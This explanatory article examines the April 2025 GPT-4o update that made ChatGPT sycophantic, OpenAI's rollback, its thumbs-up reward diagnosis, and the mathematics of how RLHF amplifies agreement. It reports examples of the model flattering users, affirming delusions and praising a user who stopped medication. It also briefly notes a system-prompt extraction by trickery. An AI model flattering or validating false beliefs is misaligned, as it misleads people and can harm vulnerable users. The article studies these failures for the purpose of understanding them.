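# Rolling back the April 2025 GPT-4o update: what it fixed and what it left in place

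## How ChatGPT is trained and why it might agree too much

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI. It runs on large language models, which are programs that take in text and calculate what is likely to come next. OpenAI added one of these models, GPT-4o, to ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it in February 2026. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Whether this fixed the problem depends on where the flattery came from. Training could have introduced it at several points, or it could develop anew within a single conversation.

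### Sycophancy and validation

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when the situation calls for correction, doubt or resistance. Validation is a broader term for affirming a user's belief, feeling or plan. Much of it is harmless. For example, it is reasonable to tell someone who feels exhausted after a funeral that their exhaustion makes sense. Validation becomes sycophantic only when it is unwarranted.

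*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that must all hold for a response to count as sycophantic rather than helpful. First, the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief, a leading question or an objection to an earlier answer. Second, the response moves towards that cue, either by agreeing outright or by building on the premise without examining it. Third, this shift does some harm, for example to accuracy or to the range of alternatives the user sees. Sympathy for a grieving user and a changed answer in response to new evidence both meet the first two conditions but not the third.

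The rule does not require a factual error, so it can catch empty praise for a mediocre poem. But somebody has to judge whether the response got worse, and judges may differ. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a narrower definition that is easier to measure: sycophantic agreement occurs when the model's answer matches the user's claim and that claim is false. In its example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model answers 5. Praise directed at the user counts as a separate behaviour, and a single response can contain both.

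Deference is when a model shifts its answer towards an opinion or claim the user has stated. Capitulation is when it drops an answer it has already given because the user objects, even though the user offers no new evidence.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a low-stakes example. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a hotel room and a late McDonald's meal. A reply that only praises the imagery breaks the rules because it doesn't mention that the poem departs from the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply praises the imagery at greater length, but it also mentions the syllables and suggests adding a sensory detail.

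Another of the document's examples has higher stakes. A user writes that television newscasters are speaking directly to them and reading their thoughts. The user finds this increasingly stressful and asks for help listing reasons why the newscasters might be targeting them. The bad reply confirms the belief and gives the reasons the user asked for, namely hidden microphones, phone taps and satellites. The good reply expresses sympathy for the stress but doesn't explain why newscasters would single anyone out. It mentions that people under stress can have such experiences, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. OpenAI's rule for such cases is to affirm the emotion without affirming the ungrounded belief.

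### Why validation can be dangerous

That rule matches clinical practice. *The who and what of validation* describes validation in psychotherapy as communicating that a person's responses make sense in the context of their life. Dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour, balances validation with work on changing behaviour. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that treating delusions also takes both support and gentle confrontation, and that a therapist who goes along with a delusion strengthens it.

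When someone has a strange idea, other people usually challenge it. Friends look doubtful, change the subject, or get worried and call someone. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, point out that a chatbot can skip this reality-testing and keep elaborating a belief for as long as the user keeps typing. They add that people with psychosis tend to reach conclusions on thin evidence, which may leave them more open to fluent confirmation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's reply, the reply strengthens the belief, and the user's next message starts from the stronger version. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because a chatbot holds no beliefs. They also caution that no reported case has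 established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

ChatGPT can cause harm without endorsing an idea outright. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who enthusiastically says that two sleepless nights have made them invincible and able to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore it with curiosity, which OpenAI conceded could subtly reinforce the idea.

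When a user expresses despair, a reply meant as sympathy can end up endorsing what the user believes. "I am a burden to everyone" sounds like a feeling, but it is also a claim about other people, and usually a doubtful one. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) describes the clinical standard, in which a therapist validates the emotion and challenges the distorted thought. One lawsuit discussed in the paper alleges that ChatGPT romanticised a man's despair as heroic before his suicide. No court had ruled on that allegation when the paper appeared.

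### The training stages

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gives the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next piece. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats pretraining as the natural starting point for understanding chatbots. OpenAI describes the stage as months of exposure to human knowledge. Its article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the public internet, outside partners, users, human trainers and researchers among its sources of training information.

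Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't consistently act like an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because its training text includes documents of both kinds. That text also includes a lot of human conversation, in which people often agree with, console and compliment each other.

Everything after this point is post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the order of the steps for ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which OpenAI trains the base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by humans or existing AI models. The model is still learning by imitation. Its weights shift to make answers like the examples more probable, so it picks up their tone as well as their content.

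Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt. The training system scores them, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores are called reward signals, and OpenAI names several: correctness, helpfulness, agreement with the Model Spec, safety and whether users like the answer. It says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting both shape the model's final behaviour. Reinforcement learning based on judgements of which answers are better is one form of preference training. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model.

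OpenAI's account gives no formula for combining the signals. The simplest would be a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is its weight. In an invented example, a user submits a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.98 to 0.68. If the approval weight rises to 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3. The flattering answer wins at any approval weight above 0.8, even though the accuracy signal works as well as before.

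### What stays outside the weights

Chatting with a deployed version of the model does not change its weights. The model's behaviour can still change, because its output depends on all the text it receives, not just the user's latest message.

Some of the text comes from OpenAI's system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The system prompt can change a chatbot's manner without any training. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a system prompt update in January 2026 that made the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. Text can also come from memory, which lets ChatGPT carry details from a user's earlier chats into new ones, so even a new conversation may start with a good deal of personal history.

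The rest of the model's input is the conversation, including ChatGPT's earlier replies. When a chat becomes too long for the model to process, ChatGPT shortens it, and OpenAI says that the cut favours the newest and most relevant material. The user may not notice the cut, which could remove an early warning but keep later enthusiasm.

A rollback replaces a deployed model's weights with those of an earlier version, without any new training. It can be a routine repair, as in June 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week of deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. By itself, a rollback doesn't change a user's stored memories or a long conversation that the user later resumes.

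### Three explanations and what each predicts

The most familiar explanation for excessive agreement is a user-approval reward, a reward signal that the developer builds from users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People often like agreement, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Reinforcement learning then makes such responses more common. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, offers the intuition that one signal can dominate the others because training tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve. It is presumably easier to train a model to agree more than to be right more often.

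If a new approval signal caused the trouble, rolling back to a version from before that signal should return ChatGPT to its earlier level of sycophancy. But OpenAI was already considering whether users liked an answer when it chose reward signals, so that training could have made the older version somewhat sycophantic too.

Another explanation is that a model agrees because it imitates agreement in its training text. Pretraining could teach this through ordinary human politeness, and supervised fine-tuning could teach it through example answers that are a little too warm. If an older model that flatters users writes some of the training text, the new model can learn to do the same. The evidence for pretraining as a source is clearer for style than for opinion. Augustin and colleagues link a chatbot's mirroring of a user's wording to pretraining, but they link sycophancy itself to human feedback,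 so the imitation explanation goes further than they do.

If sycophancy comes from imitation during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the restored version should keep much of it, because that version went through both stages and a rollback undoes neither. Removing an approval signal would not help much. Adding a signal that penalises sycophancy might, because reinforcement learning comes later and can suppress what the model learned by imitation, though perhaps only in the kinds of situation that the training covers. The other option is to change the material the model imitates. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, on a model from 2026, describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. These concern alignment in general and do not establish where sycophancy comes from.

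A model can drift during a long conversation without any change to its weights. It continues the text it is given, so after forty warm and agreeable replies, another one is a natural continuation. The user may also steer the chatbot, deliberately or not, into a role far from the polite assistant its designers intended, as Augustin and colleagues describe. OpenAI said in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may also degrade as an exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

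If ChatGPT drifts toward agreement over a long conversation, it should look good on short tests but not on long ones. A rollback might change how fast the drift sets in, since two versions of a model can differ in this. A test with only one question and one answer would miss the drift in either case.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they may well strengthen each other. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already sometimes produces, so the model may first learn flattery through imitation and then flatter more often because approval is rewarded. A model that starts a conversation more agreeable also needs to drift less before it agrees too much.

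If the restored version still flatters people in short tests, the cause could be imitation or approval rewards from earlier rounds of training. The best way to tell these causes apart would be to give the same prompts to GPT-4o's base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the finished product, but OpenAI has offered the public only finished versions. Drift is easier to isolate because a tester can keep the version fixed and vary only the length of the conversation.

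## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

By April 2025 OpenAI had been revising GPT-4o for almost a year. OpenAI counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in that time. For each one, engineers tried many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model, and evaluated that model for release.

### How OpenAI chose HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the April version. Engineers had built many candidates with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI took the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing their reactions. Four employees said that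 users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. In these checks, as OpenAI calls them, experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

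OpenAI's own account is milder. The company agrees that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says that they were more concerned about tone and style, and that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, if the channel existed before the launch, as the order of events in the *Times* account implies. Either way, the people most practised at judging ChatGPT's manner had doubts. OpenAI weighed those doubts against good test scores and happy users and decided to launch, which it later said was the wrong call.

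### Why the other checks looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, sets of test prompts that the company runs before any user sees a model, covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality. The results were generally good. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no deployment test for it. Some of its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, though their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

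The safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused mostly on malicious users who want help harming others, and also covered some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. They could miss cases where ChatGPT praises a user's grandiose idea, because that user isn't malicious and may never mention one of those topics.

That left the A/B tests, in which OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, so approval counted as success. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and being told the material was "absolutely pivotal". The praise felt good at first, but Goldman then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever admit that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up given at first would make the model look better, and the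 later doubt may not appear in the data. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the A/B tests measured something close to what the training had rewarded.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision to release the update understandable. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release. AI researchers also spend their careers improving measurable scores, so one team's unease is difficult to defend against those measurements.

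Some observers suspected that the flattery was deliberate. Romero (2025) argued in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people to keep them, and that its mistake was making the flattery too obvious. Lambert disagrees, calling the episode a training and evaluation error and reporting that user retention isn't "remotely on their radar" for the people who train chatbots' behaviour. The *Times* reported that return visits counted in HH's favour, which is in tension with that last claim, at least for whoever approved the launch. But a company can pick the version that brings people back without anyone there wanting it to flatter them.

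Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds that, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. More time might not have helped much, because the process included no test for the problem.

### Release and complaints

OpenAI began releasing the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In its release notes, OpenAI described better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he was already conceding that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping too much praise on someone.

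Users started posting screenshots right away. A Reddit user had pitched a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and described it as performance art disguised as a gag gift. According to the post's title, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT also advised putting $30,000 into the venture. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes another user who complained that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic. ChatGPT agreed, and told the user that noticing this meant "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most".

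Other replies were more worrying. CNN (2025) quotes an exchange in which a user wrote that they had stopped their medication and gone through a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on that case, according to the BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Georgetown Law describes a similar exchange in which the user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". It applauded a possible symptom of psychosis as truth instead of sympathizing with how frightening that must be, and the quoted part of its reply does not mention the medication.

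People shared these screenshots because they were funny or alarming, and some of the users were joking or testing the model. The screenshots show what the updated model could produce, but not how often. OpenAI's admission is better evidence that the problem was general, because the company had usage data as well as anecdotes. It concluded that the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

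OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that day Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025).

### The system prompt change

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI made its first repair by changing the system prompt but not the model. Changing a prompt is much quicker than replacing a model across a service that 500 million people use each week. On Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that it had "found an antidote".

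OpenAI published neither prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both by tricking ChatGPT into revealing its instructions. Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference during the conversation and to "try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI deleted this passage, along with a request for natural conversation and genuine curiosity. The new prompt told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be professional, and to "be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

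The old wording may not have caused the problem, although McLaughlin's post seemed to confirm that it had. Willison later added a correction noting that OpenAI had said the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. If ChatGPT was using the same words before the update, they can't by themselves explain why it suddenly got worse. They could still have made things worse in combination with the new model, since a model that matches the vibe of an excited or paranoid user will sound excited or paranoid.

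Lambert stresses that the update consisted of new weights as well as a new prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, said that once a developer has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and an instruction can't just switch it off. McLaughlin promised only that the model "should be slightly better". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also warned Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic may teach it to avoid only the obvious kind.

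The prompt change also makes it harder to compare ChatGPT before and after the rollback. Goldman describes the new wording as the prompt in use after the rollback, while Willison reports that OpenAI called it a temporary workaround. If the new wording stayed for a while, people got the older model with an instruction against flattery that it had not had in March, and that instruction was partly responsible for any improvement.

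### The rollback and the version that came back

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began replacing the updated model everywhere. The teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. The replacement took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday Altman said that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users should follow later that day, Fortune reported. According to Lambert, the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

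Sources disagree about which model these users got back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. OpenAI has called it only an "earlier" or "previous" version.

The rollback almost certainly restored GG, the March version. In its release notes for 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update". The same notes list earlier updates to GPT-4o on 29 January and 27 March 2025, so undoing only the latest one leads back to the March version. A return to the November version would also have undone the January and March updates. The *Times* reporters also learned that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

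The November claim may come from how OpenAI labels its models for outside developers. A dated label such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a fixed copy, while chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI released the March model to developers under the second label and planned to bring its improvements to a dated model within weeks. But Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never supplied a dated copy of the later GPT-4o, so the November copy remains the newest dated one. Anyone who looked through the dated versions for the last one before April would have found the November copy. This explanation is a guess, since the DeepLearning.AI report gives no source for its claim.

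The difference matters because Altman's complaint covered the last *couple* of updates, which included GG but not the November version. Returning to the November version would therefore have been a much larger correction than the one OpenAI made.

### What the rollback removed and what it left

The April update combined several changes, including efforts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, according to OpenAI. Restoring the earlier version removed all of them, even the useful ones. A rollback helps a great deal when a problem is urgent, because the company can fix the product before it understands the fault.

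Because the rollback removed all the changes at once, it also reveals little about what made HH sycophantic. It would have fixed the problem if a single change was responsible, but also if three changes each made the model slightly more agreeable, too slightly for a tester to notice, and together made it sycophantic. OpenAI initially leaned towards the second explanation, saying that each change had looked beneficial individually but that they may have caused the problem in combination.

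To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train more models that include some of the changes and leave out others. Three changes give 2³ = 8 possible combinations and ten give 1,024, and each combination needs its own post-training run. Developers normally test a few informative combinations, for example by leaving out one suspected change at a time. OpenAI has not published any such comparison for HH. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the episode as an example of a failure whose cause was not obvious even to the developer, and argues for testing hypotheses about the causes of such failures. OpenAI's teams did review what went into HH, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They reached that conclusion by studying how HH was trained, and could not have reached it from the rollback.

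Whatever GG had learned before April stayed, including anything its own post-training had taught it about agreeing with users. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, so GG and HH probably shared most or all of their pretraining. (The "fresher data" in the April update leaves some room for doubt.)

The memory feature also stayed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The April update changed when GPT-4o saves memories, and going back to GG presumably undid that. But OpenAI's two accounts of the incident include no mention of cleaning up what ChatGPT had saved in the meantime. If HH had saved a flattering description of a user's breakthrough that weekend, GG could have read it the following week.

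### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, contained mostly broad intentions. The company would refine its training techniques and system prompts, give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, and let users choose among several default personalities. On 2 May it followed up with specific changes to the way it approves updates:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
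- Some updates would go through an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try them and give feedback before release.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

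The first of these bears most directly on what went wrong. Under such a rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped HH. But someone would still have to decide how much unease is enough to block a launch, and good metrics will create the same pressure to launch next time. The sycophancy tests are a firmer safeguard because they measure part of what made the team uneasy.

All six promises concern future launches. GG had passed the old process in March without a deployment test for sycophancy, and OpenAI did not say it would put the restored model through the new process. Outsiders also could not easily check on progress. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

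## OpenAI's diagnosis: thumbs-up data as a reward signal

OpenAI explained the failure twice in four days, and the explanations don't quite match. On 29 April it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI gave a more technical account, in which several changes together upset the balance between its reward signals.

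### What OpenAI claimed, and how firmly

In its May account, OpenAI stated as fact that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It called the rest of its explanation an "early assessment". The changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data may each have contributed, and OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback had likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

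OpenAI did not identify the primary reward signal. It could be a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, or an automatic grader that checks answers against the Model Spec. Either way, a signal can only hold sycophancy in check if something else is pushing the model towards it. OpenAI's diagnosis therefore implies that a source of sycophancy existed before the April changes, perhaps in another reward signal or in the model before reinforcement learning.

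OpenAI also didn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal. Adding thumbs-up data weakens the older signals by reducing their share of the weighted total. Fresher data might have included kinds of prompts on which the primary signal was less reliable, and memory might have given the model more personal details to agree with, but these are guesses.

The two posts also differ on whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new. In April OpenAI said it ordinarily uses this feedback to teach models how to apply its principles. In May it said the update had introduced the feedback as an "additional" reward signal. Both can be true if earlier versions used the feedback indirectly, for example to choose training examples, and the April update made it a separate reward signal. In that case the rollback removed the separate signal but restored a model that had still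 been trained with indirect use of the feedback.

OpenAI did not publish an ablation (retraining the model with one change removed) to test this diagnosis. Its explanation rests on what its staff knew about the training and on a general belief that human feedback favours agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that many researchers repeat this belief without testing it further, and that it blames users' preferences rather than developers' decisions. In this case, OpenAI also decided how much the clicks would count.

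### From a click to a score

During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that no user has rated. Developers usually handle this by training a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how likely a new answer is to get a thumbs-up. They then use that prediction as the reward. Meta has trained a predictor of this kind on its own users' reactions, but OpenAI has not described how its version worked.

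Users usually give explicit feedback on less than a few percent of interactions, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). Those who do tend to be delighted or, far more often, annoyed. The paper mentions a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, when the corrected figure was 83%. That example comes from an earlier filing by Morandi and Viswanathan, and their new experiments use simulated clicks, so the paper offers little evidence about ChatGPT in particular. For comparison, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looks for satisfaction and frustration in the wording of software developers' messages, and finds signs of them in about 8% of conversations.

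Feedback can teach a model to flatter when users' likelihood of clicking depends on whether ChatGPT agreed with them. A surplus of annoyed users alone doesn't have this effect, because reinforcement learning favours some answers to a prompt over others, and a bias that lowers all their scores equally makes no difference.

Suppose ChatGPT corrects 1,000 people who hold a mistaken belief. Of the 900 who accept the correction, 1% click thumbs-up, giving 9 clicks. Of the 100 who resent it, 10% click thumbs-down, giving 10. Only 47% of the clicks are positive, although 90% of the people accepted the correction. Now suppose ChatGPT tells another 1,000 people that the same mistaken belief is right. Nobody notices the error, 1% click thumbs-up, and all the clicks are positive. A reward model trained on these hypothetical clicks would score agreement about twice as high as correction.

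Someone who gets an enthusiastic answer about a business idea can click thumbs-up at once but won't know for months whether the business fails, which is presumably what OpenAI meant by short-term feedback. People's reactions also change within a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which examines feedback that people type into chats, found that positive feedback was rare and that later messages often contained negative feedback. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with the business idea, but it would help less with a person whose delusion ChatGPT has been confirming, because that person may stay satisfied for a long time.

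Users with a misconception may also fail to reward correct answers. Someone who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, for example, will probably take the correct answer for a mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that feedback is more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because an independent rater may not share the writer's misconception. With thumbs-up clicks, the writer and the rater are normally the same person. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture, but if it is right, clicks are an unusually risky source of reward.

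Users also can't express a mixed opinion with a click alone, such as "I enjoyed this, but I doubt it's true". *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the feedback features in chatbot interfaces, recommends that companies discuss with different groups of the public what these systems are for, instead of fitting outputs to particular preferences. Those discussions could produce a rule against flattery, which would be hard to convey through clicks alone.

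### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when a developer optimises a model against a reward that slightly favours agreement. They start from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which training raises the expected reward but pays a price for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

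Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is the reward. The policy π is the model's probability of giving each possible answer, and π₀ is the policy before this training. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The number β sets the strength of the optimisation. A larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from π₀, so training shifts the policy further towards high-reward answers.

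This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to add up to 1. The trained policy therefore always depends on the starting policy. If two answers earn the same reward, the one that was more common before training stays more common afterwards.

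Now let *A* be 1 when an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it. The first theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement:

$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_0(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate of agreement. This is 0.21 when *p* is 30% but about 0.01 when *p* is 1%, so a model that almost never agrees with a given false belief has little agreement to amplify.

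When β is small, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher mean reward than corrections. With stronger optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 out of 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining one, which is extremely flattering, scores 5. The mean for agreement is only 0.05, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce agreement. If the model starts with 30% agreement, training with β = 1 does lower it to 28%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 93%, because the exponential gives the one flattering answer a very large weight.

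Optimisation doesn't create the bias in this analysis. The reward has to favour agreement already, at least among some high-scoring answers, and Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to the people who supply the feedback. Their model of reward learning uses comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks one. Under the common Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

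$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

If this model fits the raters, the mean reward is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower mean reward. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is appalling. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the mean reward is higher for correction. When the model fits the raters imperfectly, the result still holds if their bias is large enough compared with the error.

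Raters can be biased towards agreement without favouring one side of a debate. They could prefer answers that agree with climate sceptics when a sceptic asks and with activists when an activist asks. A dataset that balances the two sides would still teach the reward model to score agreement highly.

To test whether real rewards have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers imitates stronger optimisation. As it increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell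 on the others, as the theory predicts.

So most prompts in the test had a reward that pushed towards correction, which is roughly what OpenAI said its primary signal did. Reward models vary widely in how well they do this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where they had favoured the right answer, and measured how often they switched when the user suggested a wrong one. The rates ranged from 12% for one model on one question set to 87% for another on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

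The theory assumes unlimited feedback data and perfect optimisation, and no real training run has either. None of the reward models tested was OpenAI's. The analysis still makes OpenAI's diagnosis plausible, because it describes precisely how a reward that favours agreement can change a model. Shapira and colleagues also use the analysis to propose a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but they did not train a model with this penalty.

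### A worked example

An invented case makes it easier to see what restoring the old weights can do. A user states a false belief, and before reinforcement learning the model agrees with it 30% of the time. The primary reward scores correction one point higher than agreement, the click reward does the opposite, and β is 2. With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta (w_{\text{click}} - w_{\text{primary}})}$$

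The starting odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the click reward 0.2, the multiplier is $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.30. The odds fall to 0.13, so the model agrees 11% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the multiplier is $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49, and the model agrees 39% of the time. The table adds two more sets of weights and a model that starts at 60%.

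| Primary weight | Click weight | Agreement after training, starting from 30% | Agreement after training, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 11% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 22% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 39% | 69% |

In the third row, the developer keeps the primary weight the same and raises only the click weight. The combined reward still favours correction, but the model that starts at 30% agrees about twice as often as it did with the click weight at 0.2. This fits OpenAI's description rather well, because a developer can weaken a safeguard without changing it directly or making flattery the highest-scoring answer.

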